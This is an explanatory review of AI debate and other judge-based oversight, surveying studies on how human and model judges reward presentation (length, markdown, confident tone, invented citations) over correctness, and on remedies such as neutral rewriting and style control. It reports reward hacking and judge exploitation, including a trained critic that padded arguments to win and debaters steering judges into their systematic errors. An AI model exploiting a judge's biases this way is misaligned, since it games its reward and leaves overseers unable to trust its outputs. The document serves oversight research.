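# Removing rhetoric from arguments before they are judged: neutral rewriting, restricted formats and style control

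## Why a judge's verdict can follow presentation instead of truth

Developers train many AI systems on judgements. A person or another AI system rates what the trained system wrote, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. But when the work is long or technical, or the system knows more about the subject than the judge does, the judge has to rely partly on how the work reads.

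An argument's content is the claims, evidence and inferences it offers to support its conclusion. Its presentation is how these are expressed, including length, formatting, tone, order and confidence. A judge who cannot check the content may reward the presentation, and a system that learns from such a judge may learn to present arguments well instead of being right. Researchers have proposed a range of measures against this, many of them in work on debate, a method of supervising AI systems by having them argue.

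### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems receive the same question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, under an instruction such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them towards whatever makes winning more likely. The judge's verdict is therefore the reward, and the debaters get no separate feedback on whether their answers were true.

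Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but does not need one if both debaters are strong, because each will steer towards the point that the other cannot answer. The researchers compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot assess a master's opening move can still count the score at the end.

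"AI safety via debate" rests on a claim it calls central and empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. The hope is that being convincing would then mean raising subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship". But the paper also discusses the concern that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, and acknowledges that the first attempts to fix this seemed to make the method worse. For example, rewarding both debaters for honesty requires a definition of honesty that nobody has, and two debaters who share a reward could settle on statements that sound consistent but are both false.

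Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer, to find out what the opponent contributes. In the usual version, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls it a worst-case variant of that training. The opponent seems to matter to human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after reading arguments about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after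 a consultancy. Language models acting as judges made no comparable gains in most settings, and some got worse.

### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that scored higher. The reward can come from people's preferences, but people are slow. Irving and colleagues already expected most verdicts to come from a model that predicts human ones. In current experiments, the judge is often a model judge, a language model that decides which argument or answer wins. When such a model supplies the reward, the training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

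*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses debates in which a model solves a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticises the solution, and a weaker model judge votes eight times on who is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

Reward hacking occurs when a trained model's score rises while its real performance stays flat or falls. When the score comes from a judge, this happens through judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines the errors that concern presentation. If a change T alters the surface of an answer x but keeps its facts and logic, and s is the judge's score, then an unbiased judge satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]. Both versions should get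 the same score on average, and a significant gap between them is bias.

This kind of pressure on a judge can arise without any debate training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n candidate arguments and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* uses this method as a low-compute proxy for debate training and reports that choosing among ten candidates was enough to exploit the judge in some cases.

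### The argument for removing rhetoric

The reasoning behind the various proposals comes down to four premises.

1. Judges respond to presentation as well as to content.
2. Presentation varies independently of truth, so a wrong argument can have any presentation that a right one can.
3. Training on a judge's verdicts will find the judge's response to presentation and enlarge it.
4. It is possible to remove presentation without removing what supports the true answer.

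Someone who accepts all four premises should want the rhetoric removed before the judge reads anything. Ten cases from AI debate, model evaluation, persuasion research, courts and competitive debating test these premises, some of which are more secure than others at the outset.

Presentation can sway a judge's verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and their verdicts moved towards whichever side used devices such as padding and jargon, whether or not that side's suspect was guilty. Model judges also favour length, an authoritative tone and fluency, even when these are unrelated to correctness, according to the survey of earlier work in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). The test set in *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for a formatting bias by presenting the same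 content once with formatting and once as plain prose.

The premise that presentation is independent of truth needs qualifying, because among people presentation often does carry information. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, observes that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. A doctor who hesitates, for example, may have a reason to. But a language model can write about anything in a confident tone as easily as in a hesitant one, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* says that persuasiveness and quality diverge as tasks grow too large for a non-expert to inspect. The premise is probably best read as a claim about training, in which tone and truth may go together at first and stop doing so once tone is rewarded.

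A judge can have these weaknesses without training teaching a debater to exploit them. Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use, so their experiment cannot show that a debater would discover them. Kenton and colleagues come closer to showing this. Before they imposed a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every debate because the judge favored long text.

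Much depends on the premise that presentation can be removed from an argument, yet this premise has the least support. Presentation is hard to separate from content even in a controlled experiment. Liu and colleagues made an argument verbose by adding a supporting reason. They also planted logical fallacies, which are content because they are bad inferences. A neutral rewrite that kept every claim and inference would leave both the added reason and the fallacies in place.

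An opposing debater can point out rhetorical tricks, but this only helps if the judge accepts the point. Asked whether rewarding good debaters rewards manipulation, Michael answered that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out, and that judges can refuse arguments from a debater who isn't acting in good faith. If that were enough, there would be no need to remove rhetoric before judging, and honest debaters could explain themselves as fully as they liked. But Irving and colleagues foresaw that a judge might see one of a debater's arguments collapse and still believe another because it was emotionally convincing. In experiments on code and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic improved on consultancy only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated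 its speeches as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

The detective-story experiment does not settle this, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opposing speeches word for word. The opposing debaters therefore had no chance to answer the rhetoric that the judges read.

### Why the judge's errors matter so much for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. One of the key assumptions, called "good human input", is that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions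 judges actually get.

A judge can be reliable enough and still make mistakes, as long as they are random. Random errors help the honest debater about as often as the dishonest one, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to cancel out over training. A judge who always gives some credit for confidence makes a systematic error, so debaters are consistently rewarded for sounding confident. Buhl and colleagues give claims that play on human biases or emotions as an example of systematic error, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They suggest, among other things, letting debaters block certain types of claim that people tend to misjudge.

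*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from the institute, explains how debaters can exploit a judge's errors even when those errors are rare. Suppose that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, such as the questions they normally meet. Debaters who have trained for long enough do not draw their questions from μ, because they choose where the argument goes and therefore what the judge has to decide. If ε is 1% and the debaters learn to steer the argument into that 1%, a judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong nearly every time.

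The post also describes a partial remedy that does not change how arguments are presented. The debater who attacks a claim may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, so the claim's defender wins only with an argument that holds up whichever answers are overwritten. This works as intended for debaters with unlimited computing power, provided that someone knows the right μ. It is less clear whether it works for realistic debaters.

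Later theoretical work has left this assumption in place. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for problems that break down into sub-claims in a sufficiently stable way. The protocol models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no to any question, as they say all earlier theory does. It reduces a dispute to a question simple enough for a person to answer, but the model does not cover whether that person responds to the question's content or to its phrasing.

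In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the institute confined their agent to AI research partly because they expected less systematic bias there. A year later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic. They wrote in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research, the part of AI research that tries to make systems do what people intend, involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

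### Four kinds of remedy

In an invented dispute, a judge who has not read the lease must decide whether the tenant of a third-floor flat may keep a dog. One debater writes, "No. Clause 14 bans animals. Clause 15 makes an exception, but only for ground-floor flats, and this one is on the third floor."

The other writes, under a bold heading: "Yes, and the position is clear. Any experienced property lawyer will recognise at once that this lease takes a modern, balanced approach to animals. Clause 15 provides in terms that 'the tenant may keep one household pet'. The landlord's own letter describes the dog as well behaved. Taken together, these points leave no reasonable doubt that the tenant is fully entitled to keep the dog."

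The full text of clause 15 is: "In ground-floor flats, the tenant may keep one household pet." The terse argument is right. The polished one quotes the clause but leaves out the words "In ground-floor flats".

One remedy is style normalization, in which a trusted person or model (the rewriter) puts every argument into one neutral style before the judge reads it. The polished argument becomes something like "Yes. Clause 15 says the tenant may keep one household pet. The landlord has written that the dog is well behaved." The references to the lawyer and to the absence of reasonable doubt are gone, and the judge can see that the two sides disagree about whether clause 15 has a condition. The clipped quotation remains because it is content. A careless rewriter could also ruin the correct case by dropping the word "only" from the terse argument.

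Another approach is to restrict the format, with rules about what debaters may submit. Suppose each side gets forty words and one verified quotation, meaning one that software has checked against the source text and marked as genuine. Both sides' quotations pass the check, but the honest debater can quote clause 15 in full, and the judge can see that the shorter quotation is only part of it. This works because the condition happens to be in the same sentence. If it were in a definition thirty pages away, a single quotation could not show both passages.

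Another approach leaves the arguments unchanged and corrects the score. Style control estimates statistically how a comparison would have come out if the two texts had matched on chosen features of presentation. Suppose the polished argument wins 65 votes in 100, and thousands of other comparisons suggest that its advantage in length and formatting adds about 20 votes by itself. The corrected figure is about 45, so the terse argument wins. The correction covers only the features that someone thought to measure, so the appeal to experienced lawyers still has its full effect on the score. It also cannot distinguish padding from a long explanation that the question needed.

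The last approach is to change the judge, either by instructing the judge to ignore tone and length or by training a model judge on pairs like this one, in which the better-written argument is wrong. The judge then reads both arguments exactly as the debaters wrote them, but still does not have the lease. Discounting style makes the two arguments roughly equal in persuasiveness, and the verdict then depends on whether the judge notices that only one side has mentioned a condition in clause 15.

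## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

A researcher can measure the effect of presentation by writing the same answer in two ways and asking a judge which is better. Most such experiments use model judges and answers to ordinary questions instead of debate speeches.

### Markdown and plain prose

*Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 study by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, includes 375 pairs of answers designed for this kind of test. Soumik started with 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and made four pairs for each:

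- a short answer and a padded version of it
- the same answer twice
- the same content in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose
- an answer by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4

An unbiased judge should call all 200 of these pairs ties. Another 100 pairs test whether judges favour models from their own family, and 25 compare a complete answer with a truncated copy.

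In the original design, the markdown version always came first, so a judge that favoured whatever it read first would have seemed to favour markdown. To correct this, Soumik added the remaining 50 pairs, which repeat the originals with the prose first, and averaged the two results.

The bias score is the share of verdicts that favor the markdown version minus the share that favor the prose version. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no preference. A judge that scores +0.76 with no ties picks markdown 88% of the time. The table also gives scores for length, calculated the same way.

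| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose markdown in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | not measured | 57% |

Position mattered far less. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for the first or second place exceeded 0.04.

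For the human check, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the markdown pairs in random order and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few verdicts, the true human figure could be as high as 70%, still below all four models' rates. The comparison probably understates Llama's preference for markdown, because Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs and chose prose on only 3%, while the two people never called a tie.

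A judge's preference for formatting can change with the length of the answer. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, put a single bullet point in front of Turkish answers and asked judges whether the version with or without it was more faithful to a source text. A DeepSeek model chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the answer was one or two words long, and 81% of the time when it had sixteen words or more. For another model, GLM, the rate fell from 89% to 65%. Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, though, so a preference for one position could account for part of these figures.

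### Length

The padded answers in *Judging the Judges* averaged 178 words, against 64 for the originals, and the extra words were mostly filler. Three of the five judges preferred the padded version. But when Soumik cut full answers of about 485 words to 182, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. So the three judges that preferred padding rewarded length in addition to quality.

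Neither version in that experiment was wrong, so it cannot show whether padding makes a judge choose a wrong answer. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) padded the worse answer in pairs where one answer was known to be better. Doubling its length raised the error rates of two small models, from 24.9% to 58.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.7% to 65.7% for Mistral 7B. Cutting the padded answers back to about their original length lowered the error rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. The padding therefore seems to have caused the extra errors, rather than some other change introduced during rewriting.

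*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the same tests on two models from the 2024 generation and five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 models penalised it, often enough to reject better answers, despite instructions to ignore length. The study counted the verdicts each change reversed and subtracted the number that reversed when the same prompt was sent again. It put each kind of padding on the better answer in some trials and on the worse answer in others, because a judge that dislikes padding looks accurate if only worse answers are padded.

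A debater trained against one of these newer judges might therefore learn to be terse, and an honest debater with a complicated case could lose by explaining it. However, the weak judge in Google DeepMind's 2026 debate training still favoured long arguments.

Position effects shrank over the same period. Swapping the two answers reversed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for any of the 2026 models, not counting the reversals that repetition alone produced. The GPT-4o figure is not directly comparable with Soumik's 0.04, because Soumik used identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict, and measured only the net preference for one position. Lukassen and colleagues swapped two different answers and counted reversals in both directions.

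### Citations, scholarly words and emotional tone

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, published in July 2026, covers more kinds of change. Its researchers took answers to 4,500 questions, altered each in seven ways meant to help it and seven meant to hurt it, and had seven model judges score every version from 1 to 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original answers averaged 5.84. Some of the changes had these effects:

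| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Add an invented but plausible academic citation | 5.86 |
| Add a few scholarly words | 6.01 |
| Add a few explanatory phrases | 6.00 |
| Shorten the wording | 5.24 |
| Mark claims "citation needed" and note that no source supports them | 5.05 |
| Add a note that most reviewers disliked the answer | 4.28 |
| Add a note that the answer has been carefully revised | 6.61 |

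Scholarly wording, which could be as mild as saying that moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", helped slightly, and the invented citation hardly helped at all. For all seven judges, changes meant to hurt an answer usually had a much larger effect. On average, they lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B), while changes meant to help raised scores by at most 0.24. If the same is true of debate, a debater may gain more from making the opponent's argument look unreliable than from polishing its own. This is a guess, because the experiment had no opponents.

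The two largest effects in the table come from notes about the answer. A rule against such notes would be easy to enforce, and an opponent could point out that they prove nothing. Scholarly vocabulary is harder to forbid, but its effect was much smaller.

Invented citations had a stronger effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, but it was the opposite of the effect earlier research had described. The 2026 judges tended to turn against a good answer when it included one. They may have been right to do so, because some of the citations were implausible. A test with real citations would show whether these judges distrust references in general. If they do, an honest debater who cites evidence would be at a disadvantage.

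The same study found that emotional tone could overturn seemingly secure verdicts. It also tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary model judges were also vulnerable. By contrast, *Inside the Unfair Judge* found that an exasperated rewrite lowered the average score by only 0.07.

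The answers probably explain the difference. In the tone test by Lukassen and colleagues, both answers were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can easily spoil that advantage. Lukassen and colleagues raise this possibility, and report that some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict while others reversed almost none. The fall to 42% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of tone alone.

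### Confident and hedged wording

In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) gave participants testimony that contained the same evidence in one of two styles. The "powerless" style had many hedges, hesitations, intensifiers such as "very", and statements spoken like questions, while the "powerful" style had few. Participants who heard or read the powerful version liked the witness more and found them more credible, although the effect on credibility was weaker when witness and participant were of different sexes.

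The experiment changed several features at once, so how much hedging contributed is unknown. Adding or removing a hedge can also change the content. A witness who says "I think the car was red" claims less than one who says "the car was red", so a listener who gives the first statement less weight may be reasoning correctly.

In a later study, *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007) showed people testimony that turned out to contain an error. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could end up more credible. This is more encouraging for debate than for consultancy, where nobody points out the mistakes.

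In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the results. The workers under-reported factual errors in assertive answers, compared with the researchers' own more careful annotations. The study also offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make their mistakes harder for the people giving the feedback to notice.

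Model judges do not entirely share this human weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of certainty or doubt to correct and incorrect answers. All the judges it tested changed some verdicts, and the more capable ones changed fewer. When the wrong answer contained expressions of certainty, judges chose the right answer more often, which suggests that they preferred neutral to emphatic wording. Deleting "certainly" from a wrong argument would make such a judge more likely to accept it. These judges are now two years old, and later models may respond differently.

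### Fluency and language

Translation is an unusually thorough change of presentation because it changes every word of an answer while keeping its meaning. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a multiple-choice test that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. They showed model judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and told the judges that language should not affect their decision.

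They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that knew the subject but could read only English would show no gap, because it could recognise a correct English answer, and it could reject an incorrect one and pick the other by elimination. A gap means the judge favours the English answer whether or not it is right.

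Most judges leaned towards English when the question was in English, but they split when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained as a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the language of the question.

Model judges may prefer English answers because English tends to be the most predictable language for them. Earlier research had found that these judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the model can easily predict. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak preference for the more predictable answer, with correlations of around −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. English still had an advantage among equally predictable answers. Predictability explained less of the bias against languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, than of the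 bias against other languages.

Two debaters who both write in English would still differ in how predictable their wording is to the judge, even though a preference for English would favor neither. An argument phrased the way the judge would have phrased it could have a small advantage over one that makes the same point in unfamiliar terms.

### What happens inside a model judge

All the experiments so far compare a judge's inputs with its outputs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* also examines activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for unaltered answers formed a tight cluster, and those for most altered answers fell well outside it. Each kind of alteration shifted the activations in its own direction, and the directions became more distinct in later layers. Two other open models showed a similar pattern.

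A pattern like this might be a side effect that has no influence on the score. To test that, the researchers changed the activations directly and let the model continue. They replaced the model's activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the direction associated with a particular alteration and α sets the size of the change. With a positive α, unaltered answers received the kind of low score that the alteration would have caused. With a negative α, altered answers regained most of their lost score. A random direction of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

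The directions partly overlap. Using one alteration's direction for a different alteration had about half the effect of the correct direction, but several times the effect of a random one. A correction designed for one kind of presentation would therefore probably work only partly for others.

These directions can also be used to predict a judge's mistakes. On three test sets not used to find the directions, a simple formula based on them separated unfairly lowered scores from fair ones with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the text scored 0.63. This is evidence that the judge's errors are systematic, but it comes from small models. The harmful alterations lowered GPT-4.1's scores by less than half as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, and outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4.1's activations.

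### When a preference counts as a bias

Formatting may have legitimate value, so these preferences are not necessarily all biases. A numbered list, for example, can make a calculation easier to check. The results in *Judging the Judges* fit this idea, because the preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics, meaning they chose markdown every time, but only +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, at −0.45. Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions.

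The human check only partly addresses this objection. It indicates that people don't have as strong a preference as the judges, but the two people agreed with each other on just 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. They also chose the version they would rather use, whereas a debate judge needs the version that makes errors easier to find. Someone could dislike bullet points and still catch more mistakes with them. Testing this would require readers to check right and wrong answers in both formats.

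*Inside the Unfair Judge* tries more thoroughly to rule out real differences in quality. Six graduate students compared 500 original answers with versions reworded to change their length or tone, rating facts, logic, completeness and overall quality on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. Every average rating was within 0.06 of 3. A further round covered four of the other alterations, including the notes about reviewers, and again showed no meaningful difference. These raters saw both versions side by side, so they could easily notice that nothing important had changed, whereas a judge scoring one answer alone cannot make that comparison.

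Checks like these matter because a faulty rewrite can produce a convincing false result. Ballı measured a judge's accuracy as 32 points lower on Turkish texts than on English ones. The gap appeared again in a sample ten times larger, and a further experiment seemed to explain it. Then Ballı read some of the answers and found that a software setting had cut them off after a few words. The gap disappeared once the setting was corrected.

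A genuine bias does not change every verdict. Soumik's markdown pairs were ties by design, so they show how a judge chooses when the content favours neither answer. Typed decision models give a probability with each verdict, so they can also show how much presentation matters when the content does favour one answer. Across most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, changes in presentation reversed 30% of the verdicts that these models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also reversed confident verdicts. Two strong debaters will often leave a weaker judge close to undecided, which is when presentation has the most influence.

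## Rewriting arguments in a neutral style before judging

If presentation tips close verdicts, the most direct remedy is to keep it away from the judge. Style normalization would do this in four steps:

1. The debater writes an argument in any style.
2. The rewriter restates it in a fixed house style.
3. A checker compares the two versions and sends the rewrite back if it has lost, added or altered a claim.
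4. The judge reads only the rewritten text.

The rewriter has to preserve content and turn arguments that differ only in presentation into the same text. If R is the rewriter and T(x) is a restyled version of argument x, then R(T(x)) should equal R(x), so that even a judge with strong tastes in style would treat the two versions alike. These aims conflict. Copying every argument word for word would preserve all the content but also all the rhetoric, while reducing each one to "this debater says yes" would remove both.

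Zhou and colleagues used a small version of this procedure in their work on language bias. They gave a model two short answers and a sample of a language model's ordinary writing, and asked it to rewrite both answers in the sample's style. The rewrites had to be identical except for a marked part containing the answer. The prompt then listed questions for checking the rewrites, such as whether the unmarked parts matched and whether the rewriter had invented any phrasing. A debate speech would be harder to check because its content is spread over many sentences.

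The clearest proposal for rewriting comes from *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, an online essay about AI systems that are somewhat better than people at persuasion. It suggests having a weaker model rephrase a frontier model's output before anyone reads it, perhaps only at first or when there are signs of manipulation. The essay assumes that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation, so rephrasing is attractive because nobody has to detect it. But the proposal is meant for ordinary conversations, which have no opponent or verdict.

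No published experiment appears to have tested style normalization inside an AI debate, so the evidence on rewriting has to come from other settings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early debate experiment, recommends nearly the opposite of normalization, with debaters writing free text, judges able to ask them for clarification, and the verdict resting on the whole transcript.

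### Restyling the answers of language models

Model judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. If this is partly because they favor their own style, putting both answers into one style should weaken the preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 everyday requests in *Beyond the Surface*. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer and subtracted how often a panel of other models chose it. The subtraction matters because the judge's own answer may actually be better. In a separate check, the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

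A third model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style. Excess preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version. A "humorous" style had a smaller effect on two Qwen models, whose excess preference fell from 8.4 to 5.9 and from 2.0 to 1.2. Neither style was neutral, so the reductions probably came from giving both answers the same style. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining preference may come from content.

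Their check on the rewriter was weak. They converted one model's original and rewritten answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and plotted the two sets, which overlapped heavily. Such a plot can show that the rewritten answers stayed on topic, but it would probably not reveal a missing "not" or "only".

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the researchers concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made judges choose correctly more often. Mistral Small's rate of correct choices, for example, rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both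 answers would be in its own style. This increased self-preference, although they had expected it to fall again. With the difference in style gone, the judges seemed to choose whichever answer they agreed with.

Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Chen and colleagues used an outside rewriter on both answers, and many everyday requests have no single right answer that a judge could already favor. Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite one answer, on questions it had already got wrong. They did not test paraphrasing on questions the judge had got right, where relying on its own opinion would have helped, so the effect on overall accuracy is unknown. Their result is still a warning for debate, which is meant to help weak judges whose own opinions are not good enough. Removing style may leave such a judge with little but its prior opinion.

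Rewriting also cannot fix judging errors that presentation did not cause. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) restated 72 student mathematics solutions in a standard format while keeping their logic. A model judge had misgraded each original by at least two points. After the rewriting, it still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least that much and gave exactly the right mark to only 2.8%. The judge apparently had trouble with the students' reasoning rather than their untidy writing.

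### Cancer-trial abstracts with the spin removed

Medical researchers have tested neutral rewriting on expert readers. In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. The SPIIN trial, reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014), used abstracts from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions still favoured the treatment.

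The preparation closely resembled the four-step procedure, with people doing the rewriting. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, one researcher rewrote each of 30 abstracts under written guidelines. Another checked the result independently, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. Each new version had to be within 25 words of the original's length. Both versions used generic names such as "treatment A" so that readers could not draw on prior knowledge of the drug.

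The researchers randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without, and did not tell them the purpose. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

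Clinicians also rated the trials as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin (4.5 versus 5.1). Perhaps the overselling made them suspicious. If so, the neutral version made a weak study look sounder, and rewriting debate arguments neutrally could do the same for a dishonest debater's argument.

The rewriters changed content as well as tone, so the 0.71 points do not measure tone alone. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one pair of abstracts about a breast cancer treatment. The original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, while the rewrite concluded that it was "not more effective". The rewriter also added figures on deaths and treatment failure, and left out a result that slightly favoured treatment A.

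Even the neutral conclusion is stronger than the trial's results support. The trial's hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. That interval is compatible with progression anywhere from 26% slower to 14% faster on treatment A, so the trial established neither conclusion.

Later trials found larger effects among people without medical training. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues showed patients and carers news stories about drug studies. Average ratings of benefit were 1.7 to 2.3 points lower without spin. However, slides from Cochrane France's *Distorsion des resultats de la recherche clinique* (2024) show that the rewriters added cautions as well as deleting spin, which changed the stories' content.

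Model judges may benefit more from a good rewriter than clinicians do. When Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models, the models rated the treatments 3.38 points higher on average with spin than without. But models may also make poor rewriters. The same 22 models wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three model evaluators rated the benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a version with spin. Nobody had told the models to remove the spin, though some could recognise it when asked, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified the abstracts containing spin with 97% accuracy. A rewriter therefore needs explicit instructions to look for distortion, since simplifying the language does not remove it.

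### A worked example

Suppose that two debaters disagree about whether treatment A is better than treatment B. The figures here come from the breast cancer abstract, but the debater is fictional. The argument for treatment A reads:

"This is not a close call. Patients on A went a remarkable 5.4 months before their cancer progressed, against a mere 3.4 on B. When A worked, it worked for 19.0 months rather than 10.8, perhaps because tumours are slower to become resistant to it. The trial could not rule out chance for the first result, but ask anyone with advanced cancer whether two more months are worth having."

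A rewriter might produce this:

"Treatment A is better than treatment B. Median time to progression was 5.4 months with A and 3.4 months with B. This difference was not statistically significant. Median duration of response was 19.0 months with A and 10.8 months with B, because tumours become resistant to A more slowly."

| Outcome | Parts of the argument |
|---|---|
| Removed | "Not a close call", "remarkable", "a mere", and the invitation to imagine a patient |
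| Kept | All four figures, the admission about chance, and the choice of which results to mention |
| Changed by accident | "Perhaps because" became "because". The word "median" appeared, correctly, although the debater had not used it. The claim that two months matter to patients disappeared. |

A checker who goes through the claims one at a time should notice the missing "perhaps". The lost claim about the value of two months is easier to overlook because the debater made it through an emotional question. Deleting the question removed a relevant reason along with the emotion.

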